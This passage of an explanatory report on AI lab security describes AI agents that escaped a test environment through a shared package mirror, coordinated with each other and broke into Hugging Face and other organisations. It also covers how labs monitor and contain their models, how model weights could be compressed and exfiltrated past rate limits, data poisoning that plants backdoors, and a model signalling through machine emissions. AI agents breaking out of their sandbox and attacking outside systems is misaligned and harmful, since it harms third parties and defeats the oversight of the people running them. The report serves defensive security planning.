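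1 − (1 − 0.01⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001%

If they share what they find, each step needs only one agent to solve it:

(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)⁴ ≈ 99.98%

The real difference is smaller because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. Even so, a lab that measures only what a single agent can do may badly underestimate what a thousand can do together.

The agents also divided up the work. One acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine whose assignments traced back to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others.

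The earlier derivation for a package mirror would have caught only part of this. A serving machine with no route to the internet would have closed the way out that the agents used, but none of the three invariants prevented one agent from leaving a note that another could read. Artifactory's designers did not set out to keep its users' activity separate, so the agents needed nothing beyond ordinary permission to install packages. A laboratory that wants its agents to act separately needs a fourth invariant:

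- No test workload can observe anything that another has done.

This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, applied to users who happen to be copies of the same program.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the mirror from the affected research environment in July. In August it described a new design that requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer that isolates code more strongly than a container does. Each of these workloads also has two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so that no single compromise should be enough to reach the internet.

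The company also cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program holds all the time instead of only when a task requires them. In the July incident, agents that gained control of one system found credentials there for several others. With fewer standing privileges, an attacker who breaks into one system finds less there to use against others.

OpenAI also changed its monitoring, which before July had focused on internal coding agents and frontier training runs and did not cover every run that used tools. OpenAI said in August that detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

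This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it watches. If total computing power is fixed, only 100 of every 120 units would be left for research, a loss of one-sixth. The 20 per cent figure is an average, and OpenAI says the amount varies a lot between workloads.

OpenAI claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company designed the system knowing what to look for. An earlier alarm would also have achieved little by itself, since responders received an alarm on 27 June, understood roughly what was happening and let the run continue. Requiring staff to pause unless they can rule out a real problem addresses that failure more directly than better detection.

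In later tests, OpenAI found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers in July, about seven would have remained. A large joint project would have been harder to sustain with seven agents, but a single agent had been enough to start the message board.

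The changes delayed research. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. It had also concluded that Astra, a model it says was not involved in the incident, posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

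### Misconfigured tests at other laboratories

Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the intrusions by Anthropic's models happened during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. One of the models published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a Meta model under development reached the internet and hacked a third party's system because an outside testing company had misconfigured the test.

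| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the boundary | In place, but agents found a way through a shared service | Misconfigured | Misconfigured by an outside tester |
| Known victims | Hugging Face and accounts at other services | Three organisations | One third party |
| Would a simple connection check have helped? | No, because the network refused direct connections | Probably | Probably |

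The last row is an inference from these accounts. The hourly connection check suggested earlier is an easy way to catch configuration mistakes, and Meta's case shows that it should also run at any contractor that tests the laboratory's models. At OpenAI, the same check could have passed throughout the incident. Finding a route like the one through the mirror takes a tester that searches for a way out as persistently as the agents did. This is one reason OpenAI now wants its own models to test its invariants continuously.

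OpenAI's spokesman said in November that "every major AI lab" had identified the same challenge. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) names two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, whose systems had broken into places they should not have, but does not mention Google.

### Disclosures since October

Financiarul, following Fortune, now reports that the July attack was one of more than 100 cases in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including US government websites. By mid-October, OpenAI had decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, citing safety problems, and had suspended training of its most advanced systems.

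California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, relaying a report by NBC News, adds that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of these cases. No court has tested the allegations. The total is a poor measure of severity, because an agent that opened one forbidden web page and 700 agents that broke into a company could each count as one incident. OpenAI still ranks the July attack as the most severe it has found, according to its monthly disclosures page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

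On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work on its premises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
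- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

These are mostly studies of how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice. None of the descriptions mentions an attempt to break the network isolation, so the outsiders may leave it to OpenAI's own security staff to test the weakness that mattered most in July.

Their access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Internal messages would probably be more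 useful than model checkpoints for understanding 27 June, because people made the crucial decision that day.

### An ordinary lapse or a new adversary?

California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Some security specialists also see familiar problems. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* points out that containers are weak barriers because programs inside them share the core of the machine's operating system. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) urges colleagues to keep the event in perspective but accepts that AI is making real advances in offensive security.

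This reading has a lot of support. A shared credential, a shared service with internet access and an alarm that nobody acted on would look bad in any company's audit. OpenAI itself says that groups of agents do not change the rules of security intrusions and that old principles such as least privilege still apply.

Others think that describing the incident as a botched test misses what was new. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* acknowledges that a perfect environment would presumably have contained the model, but still regards the incident as a misaligned AI going rogue. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators calls it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents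 as agents improve.

Each side of the lawsuit benefits from its own version of events. The state has a stronger case if the attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI looks less careless if the attacker was unprecedented.

The events of early July are the best test of the two readings. OpenAI found the break-in on 5 July, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests two days later. Within a day or so, agents reached the internet again through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. The repairs might have delayed a human intruder for weeks, but they barely delayed the agents. However, OpenAI had left the shared mirror in the same position, so the episode is stronger evidence against patching than against isolation.

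Training makes this incident harder to treat as an ordinary security lapse. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the mirror. This weakness probably helped the model learn to do what it did in July. A laboratory that discovers such a weakness therefore has to fix it and also find out which models trained while it was open. OpenAI eventually stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

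The lapse explains why the July attack succeeded, and better isolation would probably have stopped it. The lab's threat model still needs a separate entry for its own models, because defences against outsiders and employees don't account for an attacker that the lab trains, copies and supplies with computing power. That entry has to cover every capable model from the start of training. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, so a review tied to product launches would have missed it.

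## How does a threat model lead to particular defences?

Suppose a lab has trained but not released a model with a trillion parameters. The weights are stored on a training cluster, and the lab wants to stop anyone outside from getting a working copy. The thief could be an intelligence service, an employee or the model itself. Their methods would differ, but any theft over the network has to meet the same four conditions.

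| Condition | What would make it false | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| The thief reaches the weights | No unapproved person or program can open the files | Approval by two people, expiring access, signed code |
| The thief reads them unencrypted | Only the processor itself can decrypt them | Confidential computing |
| Enough bytes leave | Outgoing connections are too slow or lead only to approved places | Rate limits, allowlisted egress |
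| Nobody stops the transfer in time | Staff notice it and cut the connection before it finishes | Monitoring and a fast response |

A thief needs all four conditions, so a perfect defence against any one would be enough. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains that some digital secrets, such as the master keys used to certify websites, can be kept permanently offline, but weights are useful only on machines that people and programs can reach. The lab therefore can't protect the weights by keeping them offline, and has to make several conditions hard to meet at once.

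The byte condition is the one that most favours the lab, because the files are so large.

### How long the transfer takes

The basic calculation is a division:

time = size ÷ outbound rate

One trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the thief can use the whole connection.

| Outbound rate | Full weights | After tenfold compression |
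|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

A slow connection only delays the thief, so its value depends on whether anyone notices. If the lab has a fixed chance p of detecting and stopping the transfer each day, the chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds is:

(1 − p)ᵀ

At 1 megabit per second, a thief who faces a 1 per cent chance of detection each day has a 39 per cent chance of getting the full weights, or 91 per cent if they compress the weights first. If the daily detection chance is 10 per cent, the thief almost never succeeds without compression, but still has a 38 per cent chance with it. When the daily detection chance, p, is small, the thief's chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by T, the number of days the transfer takes. Halving the outbound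 rate therefore helps about as much as doubling the daily detection chance, and the lab can choose whichever is cheaper.

The lab can also run the calculation backwards. If it wants at least 30 days to notice a theft and assumes tenfold compression, it has to limit the entire cluster's outbound traffic to about 0.3 megabits per second, roughly enough for two streams of compressed audio.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

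Developers often compress models two- or even fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much more compression this allows. The method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared codebook, then encodes the remaining error the same way. A short period of further training then restores much of the lost ability.

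One measure of the results was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The original models store each parameter in 16 bits.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU after repair | MMLU originally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 56.5 |
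| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost only 1.6 points at 14-fold compression. Repairing it took a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the text it was originally trained on. At the same size, a leading method designed to keep compressed models runnable did no better than guessing.

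The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points despite being compressed less. But its repair training used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model compresses badly or needed more training afterwards.

Brown and colleagues nevertheless claim that attackers could achieve 16- to 100-fold compression with minimal loss. The upper part of that range relies on a result for Llama-3-70B, whose weights changed very little when compressed to 0.1 bits each. They measured the numerical error in those weights but did not run full tests of the rebuilt model, so the small error suggests that the model would still work but doesn't guarantee it.

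The illustrative case assumes tenfold compression from one byte per parameter, which leaves 0.8 bits per parameter. That lies between two of the results for the smallest model, one with almost no loss and one with a clear loss. Tenfold compression is a sensible assumption for a defender, though nobody has publicly demonstrated it on a model with a trillion parameters.

The study also estimates how long a theft would take from a server that answers the public. It assumes that the attacker already controls the server, can read the weights unencrypted, and hides the data in ordinary replies to accounts under their control. The first two conditions are therefore already met, and the calculation concerns only the last two:

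T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker uses, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, 32-fold compression, up to 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of up to a tenth, and a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection.

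If each user receives ten pages of text a day, the largest of these values give a time of 6,000 days for the full weights and 188 days for the compressed weights. Compression raises the chance of success from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. If each user also receives one image a day, the time falls from 118 days to less than four.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, the 188-day theft succeeds only 15 per cent of the time. Using 200,000 accounts without arousing suspicion would also be very hard. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 used about 24,000. With that many accounts, the compressed theft takes over four years through text alone, or a month if the replies include images. Brown and colleagues also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines, which might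 attract attention.

An unreleased model has no customers, so this route doesn't exist for it. That is a good reason to keep it away from the machines that serve the public.

### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing a model's weights to make theft more difficult or easier to trace. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would lengthen a ten-day theft to eleven days at most.

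Another defence keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. In the attention mechanism, two blocks of weights, W_Q and W_K, affect the result only through their product. The lab can therefore transform one with a matrix O and the other with its inverse, and the model behaves exactly as before:

(O⁻ᵀW_Q)ᵀ(OW_K) = W_QᵀO⁻¹OW_K = W_QᵀW_K

But a thief can use the unchanged product to work out how the rearranged pieces correspond. The researchers recovered one working layer in tens of training steps using a smaller related model. Recovering a whole model without one appeared much harder, so the defence may still hinder a thief.

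The researchers preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit label recording when and where a copy was made. It took 0.1 seconds to compute for the layer they tested and remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. But repairing the compressed Qwen2-1.5B model took about 800 times as many tokens, and the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove the label. Even a durable watermark would only help the lab identify which copy had leaked.

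### Where a rate limit stops working

A rate limit does not protect small secrets. A 20-kilobyte description of a training method gets through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 0.16 seconds. To make the transfer take a day, the lab would have to slow the connection to less than two bits per second. The next defence is therefore to allow connections only to approved destinations. But the package mirror showed that even an approved connection can carry a short message, so the lab also has to use compartments to limit who and what can read the method.

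Legitimate traffic from a successful product can also exceed the cap of 10 megabits per second. A service that sends a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second. If the lab raised the cap to that rate, a thief who could use the whole connection would have the terabyte in less than three days.

The lab should therefore serve released models from a separate cluster, with its own limit, and reduce the traffic that cluster needs. Compressing the replies fourfold would reduce the service's traffic to 8 megabits per second, below the original cap. Brown and colleagues also suggest producing images and speech on separate servers, so that the servers with the language model's weights need to send only text.

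Data carried out on a disk bypasses the network. Someone who takes a terabyte out of the building on a half-hour journey moves data at about 4.4 gigabits per second, over 4,000 times the slowest limit in the table. To defend against this, the lab needs physical protection and a way to make the data on a stolen disk unreadable.

There are less obvious ways around the limit too. Ten connections capped at 1 megabit each give a thief 10 megabits in total. A system administrator may be able to raise the cap, as may an intruder who steals that administrator's password. A researcher may copy a checkpoint to ordinary company storage, where the cluster's cap doesn't apply. Each of these corresponds to an assumption that the lab can turn into an invariant:

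- All outbound connections from the weight cluster together carry no more than 1 megabit per second.
- No single person or program can raise that limit or add a destination.
- No readable copy of the weights exists outside the cluster.
- No storage device leaves the building without approval from two people.

The lab can test the speed limit by trying to send a large harmless file, and it can search its other storage for files whose checksums match the weights. This search will find a renamed copy but not a compressed one, so the third invariant also needs technical restrictions on where the cluster can write data.

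### Controlling access to the weights

Requiring approval by two people prevents one stolen account or one dishonest employee from opening the weights alone. Anthropic was introducing this practice in 2023. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

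In June 2024, OpenAI described a similar arrangement for its research clusters. A service called AccessManager sends each access request to the people whose approval the policy requires, and permission to use sensitive resources lapses unless someone renews it. The service also uses GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that meets the researcher's needs, and people then check the suggestion. This addresses a common cause of excessive access, since a broad role is easier to find than the right one.

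A second approver helps only if they're willing to refuse. If colleagues approve 19 out of 20 plausible requests without checking them, a thief with one stolen account still succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Requiring a reason for each request makes checking easier, as does sending requests to someone who knows the project.

Requiring a colleague to approve each request for access to the model's files takes up researchers' time. If a lab's staff make 200 requests a day and each takes a colleague five minutes, approvals use nearly 17 hours a day. When a training run fails at three in the morning, two people now have to be awake to deal with it. The lab can reduce the number of requests by letting researchers run the model through an interface that never exposes the files, so that few of them need direct access.

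Expiring access limits how long a thief can use a stolen permission. Someone who needs the weights for ten hours a month but has permanent access creates a needless risk during the other 700-odd hours. By February 2026, Anthropic required the cloud accounts with the most privileges to log in again every hour. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could copy 4.5 gigabytes in an hour, less than half a per cent of the terabyte. The company also rejects sensitive requests from outside approved networks, so a thief can't simply use a stolen credential from their own computer. Neither measure helps much if the thief has installed a program that keeps running inside the network. Hourly logins can also interrupt long jobs unless those jobs have separate, narrowly limited accounts.

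Requiring signed code addresses that remaining problem, because the machine won't run anything an intruder has added. Anthropic allows only approved programs on employees' devices and requires signatures on changes to its most sensitive code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes and says the new rules haven't significantly slowed its engineers, though it gives no measurements. On OpenAI's clusters in 2024, several people had to approve code before it could change the infrastructure, and automated checks enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day.

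Signing is much more disruptive on the research cluster than on laptops. A researcher who changes one line to see what happens can't run it until someone has tested and signed the new version. Thiergart and colleagues accept this disruption inside the isolated enclaves where their draft standard keeps the weights, and ban interactive coding there. A lab could relax the rule by letting researchers try code on small public models and requiring signatures only for code that accesses valuable weights.

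A valid signature also doesn't prove that a program is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues warn about attacks that combine several individually authorised operations to remove data. For example, a lab might approve one program that saves intermediate results and another that sends results to a dashboard, without noticing that together they can send out weights. Reviewers therefore have to consider which approved programs can pass data to each other.

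### Keeping the weights encrypted outside the chip

Most organisations encrypt their disks and network connections, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. An intruder who controls the machine while the data is decrypted can read the model weights in its memory. Confidential computing moves the decryption into the processor, so the rest of the machine handles only encrypted data.

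The processor contains a secret key that identifies it, and it uses this key to sign a report of the firmware it's running, a process called attestation. The lab checks the report and, if the processor is genuine and correctly configured, releases the weights in a form that only that processor can decrypt. The processor blocks the rest of the machine from reading its working memory and encrypts anything it sends out. In training, thousands of processors exchange data constantly, so they must also authenticate each other and encrypt the data they exchange.

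If confidential computing works, an attacker who steals a disk or takes over the host computer gets only encrypted files. But the weights must be readable on the AI processor, so an attacker who can run their own program there can still read them. Confidential computing therefore depends on allowing only signed code to run on the processor.

In May 2024, OpenAI considered the technology for AI processors promising but immature, and pointed out that earlier versions for ordinary processors had vulnerabilities. It still had gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell processors still depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. The manufacturers' threat models also exclude physical attacks, so a lab that worries about someone opening a machine can't rely on the technology alone.

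Adopting confidential computing across research would be a large project. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, a study of whether the company could use it throughout model development was one of several candidate projects in February 2026, but by April the company had selected two others. Researchers would lose some convenience because ordinary debugging tools often read memory that confidential computing hides. Those who study a model's internal activity would need approved programs that run on the protected processor and release only the necessary measurements.

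### Controlling what leaves the network

In OpenAI's 2024 architecture, the research environment blocked outgoing traffic by default and permitted connections only to an allowlist of internet destinations. OpenAI kept the list short by using private links, which connect the environment to cloud services without going over the public internet. It also connected the storage for model weights the same way.

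An allowlist limits where a thief can send data, but not how much they can send to an approved destination. If the list includes a large storage service, the thief may be able to rent space there too, so a private link to the lab's own account is safer than general permission to contact the provider. OpenAI describes restricting destinations but doesn't mention a limit on volume, and it withholds the details of how it detects intruders.

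An allowlist is also only as strong as the services on it, as the July 2026 escape through the package mirror showed.

For researchers, the main drawback is that new tools fail until someone approves the addresses they need. OpenAI said in 2024 that exceptions were sometimes vital for research, provided that other safeguards compensated for them. This is reasonable, but exceptions tend to remain in place after the experiments that required them have ended. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry date, just like access to the weights.

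Limits on volume are less common. Anthropic added more than 100 security measures in 2025 and singled out its egress bandwidth limits as more unusual and experimental. They restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights, and the company's security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

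At that stage, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. In February 2026, it still claimed only that the limits made stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It has not said what rate it permits, so outsiders can't use that rate in the calculation above. Anthropic's stated protection also excluded state attackers who specifically target the company and insiders with access to systems that process the weights, though rate limits and two-person approval could hinder both.

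Hardware can enforce a limit more reliably than software. An intruder who takes over a router may be able to change its settings, but can't make a physically slow connection carry more data. The lab can't raise the limit when it needs to either, so sending its own model to another site at 1 megabit per second would take the same 93 days. Thiergart and colleagues, who want a physical limit, would use encrypted disks for larger transfers. The disks create another route out, which needs two-person approval and a separate channel for the keys.

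A bandwidth limit would most hinder training across several sites. If two sites each had to send the other a terabyte of updates a day, they would need about 93 megabits per second in each direction. A lab limited to 1 megabit per second would have to train at one site, send far smaller updates, or carry disks between sites.

### Noticing the transfer in time

A rate limit of 1 megabit per second lets the thief remove at most about 11 gigabytes a day, or 1 per cent of the terabyte. The security team can monitor the amount sent each day, but a patient thief can stay below every daily threshold, so the team should also count the total sent to each destination over weeks.

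Checking outgoing data for theft is easier on machines that serve a finished model than on a research cluster, because serving machines do one predictable job and everything they send should look like a normal reply. Brown and colleagues caution that legitimate use varies a lot, which can hide malicious activity. A stricter check recomputes a sample of replies to confirm that the approved model would have produced them, which gives a thief less freedom to hide data in the wording.

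Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype of this check, which it calls inference verification, on the systems that serve its models. The prototype was meant mainly to detect tampering with the model, but the same check could hinder theft. Anthropic also introduced signatures for all its internal token traffic, which have so far caught one extremely rare, harmless fault. For researchers, the drawback of such checks is mostly the computing power they use, though false alarms also cause delays by stopping legitimate jobs.

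Defenders have to stop the transfer before it finishes. If the compressed weights take 22 hours to transfer, an alarm after 10 hours is useful only if someone can cut the connection within the next 12. A lab whose staff investigate alarms the next working day should use a lower rate limit or let the monitoring system cut the connection automatically.

### Protecting the building

Physical protection is needed to stop someone from carrying data out on a disk, which the network limits don't prevent. OpenAI lists round-the-clock monitoring, destruction of old data, two-person rules, and bans on bringing data-storage devices into or out of the data centre. It also proposes research into remote switches that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data after an intrusion. Such a switch protects confidentiality but puts availability at risk, since anyone who can trigger it can stop research or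 destroy the weights. The lab would need a protected backup and strict control over who can use the switch.

Researchers rarely need to enter a data centre, so these rules hinder them less than restrictions on code or network access. When equipment fails, though, they wait longer for repairs because technicians need an escort and broken disks can't go back to the manufacturer. The burden grows if the lab applies similar rules to offices where people can work directly with the weights.

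A completely isolated network would combine many of these measures, at a much higher cost. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It then built prototypes to find out how much they would slow its work, and gave less attention to the physical protection they would also need. Its October update doesn't give the size of the slowdown, but the company now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments in the near future. Running finished models is easier to isolate than research, because the machines do the same job every day, while researchers may need to install new libraries during an experiment.

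## How strong should the defences be, and against whom?

A completely isolated network may be worth its cost against a state's top-priority operation, but not against a hobbyist. RAND therefore defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each for a system that should withstand attackers at the operational capacity level with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5. A lab protecting its insights also has to secure the related weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

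| Level | Attackers it should stop | New measures for weights | New measures for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's data centres, multifactor login, access logs | Private copies of AI tools for internal tests, intrusion alarms |
| 2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
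| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable disks |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, four layers | Encryption between compartments, soundproof rooms, travel rules |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers | Government-style clearance, work only at approved sites |

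Both scales are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also needs everything from SL1 and SL2.

### What changes from one level to the next

SL1 mostly involves buying good products and turning on their security settings. RAND advises labs at this level not to write their own security tools, because they would probably introduce more flaws than they fixed. At SL2, labs apply similar measures everywhere, because an opportunist can get in through one neglected account.

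At SL3, the lab has to assume that the attacker has access or knowledge the lab didn't expect. The attacker may be an employee, may know of a flaw the lab hasn't found, or may have studied the system for longer than its developers did. The lab therefore can't depend on any single defence.

At SL4, the lab stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights, and it starts vetting its investors. At SL5, the lab puts security ahead of keeping the system running. If an isolated system fails, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to find the fault, and if the lab loses an encryption key, nobody can recover it.

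The growing number of layers has a simple mathematical justification. If an attacker has the same chance q of getting through each of n independent layers, the chance of getting through all of them is qⁿ. Suppose the lab wants to keep that chance to about 10 per cent:

0.32² ≈ 0.56⁴ ≈ 0.75⁸ ≈ 10%

To stop an attacker about nine times in ten, two independent layers of defence would each have to succeed about two times in three, while eight would each have to succeed only one time in four. The lower requirement is more realistic against a state that can probably defeat any particular defence. But layers that share an administrator's password or a supplier's software are not independent, and a single flaw could defeat several of them.

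RAND defines the top level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could yet achieve SL5.

The scale for insights puts heavier restrictions on people. ISL1 and ISL2 add little to what a careful company already does, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to start noticing the constraints at ISL3. At ISL4, employees must report certain relationships and take mandatory holidays, because a replacement may notice something the usual person has been hiding. The lab also plants false information to help trace leaks. ISL5 rules out remote work, restricts travel and may require living quarters on site. No one may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

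A lab can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks adversaries are more likely to go after the weights. That is reasonable for a company that sells access to a model, but makes less sense for one whose advantage is a training method that a visitor could learn in a short conversation.

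The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some said the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about the rate limit, which some thought would scarcely affect legitimate work and others called both ineffective and very disruptive. The upper levels are therefore informed proposals, and no lab has shown publicly that a system built to them would withstand the attackers in their definitions.

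### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though this doesn't mean that they or their companies endorse it. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

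The adversary is an OC5 operation, and the SL5 standard covers theft, sabotage and loss of availability. The lab develops, trains and runs its protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Encrypted links can connect several sites to this network, including remote offices, but every site must meet the full SL5 requirements. Two encryption devices from different manufacturers protect each link, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

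This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the machines that need to read the weights. An enclave has to fit in one facility and can run only tested and signed code. The experiments that AI models design and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments where code doesn't need a full human review. The lab can therefore still try new ideas quickly, as long as the code never gets direct access to the weights.

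A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth protects the enclave even if nobody notices a theft in progress. To stay within it, Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. Alternatively, the protected model could send out only a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs, so a lab with a small model and a huge volume of research output would need another defence.

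The buildings follow US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secret material. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors to stop one person from following another inside. Racks in the enclaves reduce the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion, to protect against spies who reconstruct data from stray signals. Thiergart and colleagues also consider that an advanced model could vary its machine's emissions to send messages.

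The lab assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a background questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the lab also interviews staff at the top two levels and people who know them. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The lab rescreens staff at the highest level every 13 months and those at the lowest level every 18 months.

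This first version concentrates on requirements that take years to meet. Chip companies have to include security features before they finalise a design, so a lab that asks for them when it buys the chips is too late. The lab also has to build shielded facilities and train people to vet its staff.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge three major open questions. One is whether a private company can vet people well enough, since it has no access to a government's secret records, and privacy law in states such as California may restrict how closely it can monitor employees. Another is how to compare background checks on staff from different countries, which is a serious gap for an industry that recruits internationally.

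Another open question is whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. The draft requires labs to hold all outside data in a separate staging area, screen it automatically, and have people review suspicious items. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods can't stop a sophisticated attacker. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter caught 99 per cent of such documents, an attacker could expect to get 250 past it by submitting 25,000, or fewer if they could study how it works. Human reviewers wouldn't catch those 250, because they review only what the filter flags.

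The third concerns links between sites. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, which may rule out training one model across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues would consider relaxing this rule if someone could show that encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state. Otherwise, they speculate that sites could exchange training updates once a day on encrypted disks.

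The draft also classifies misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but it has no measures specifically for them yet. It argues that defences against states also address much of this threat, which is partly true. Complete isolation would have closed the route to the internet that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, but it wouldn't by itself have stopped them from sharing discoveries or taking over OpenAI's own internal systems. A lab could therefore meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still need a separate threat-model entry for its own models.

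### Whom the companies say they defend against

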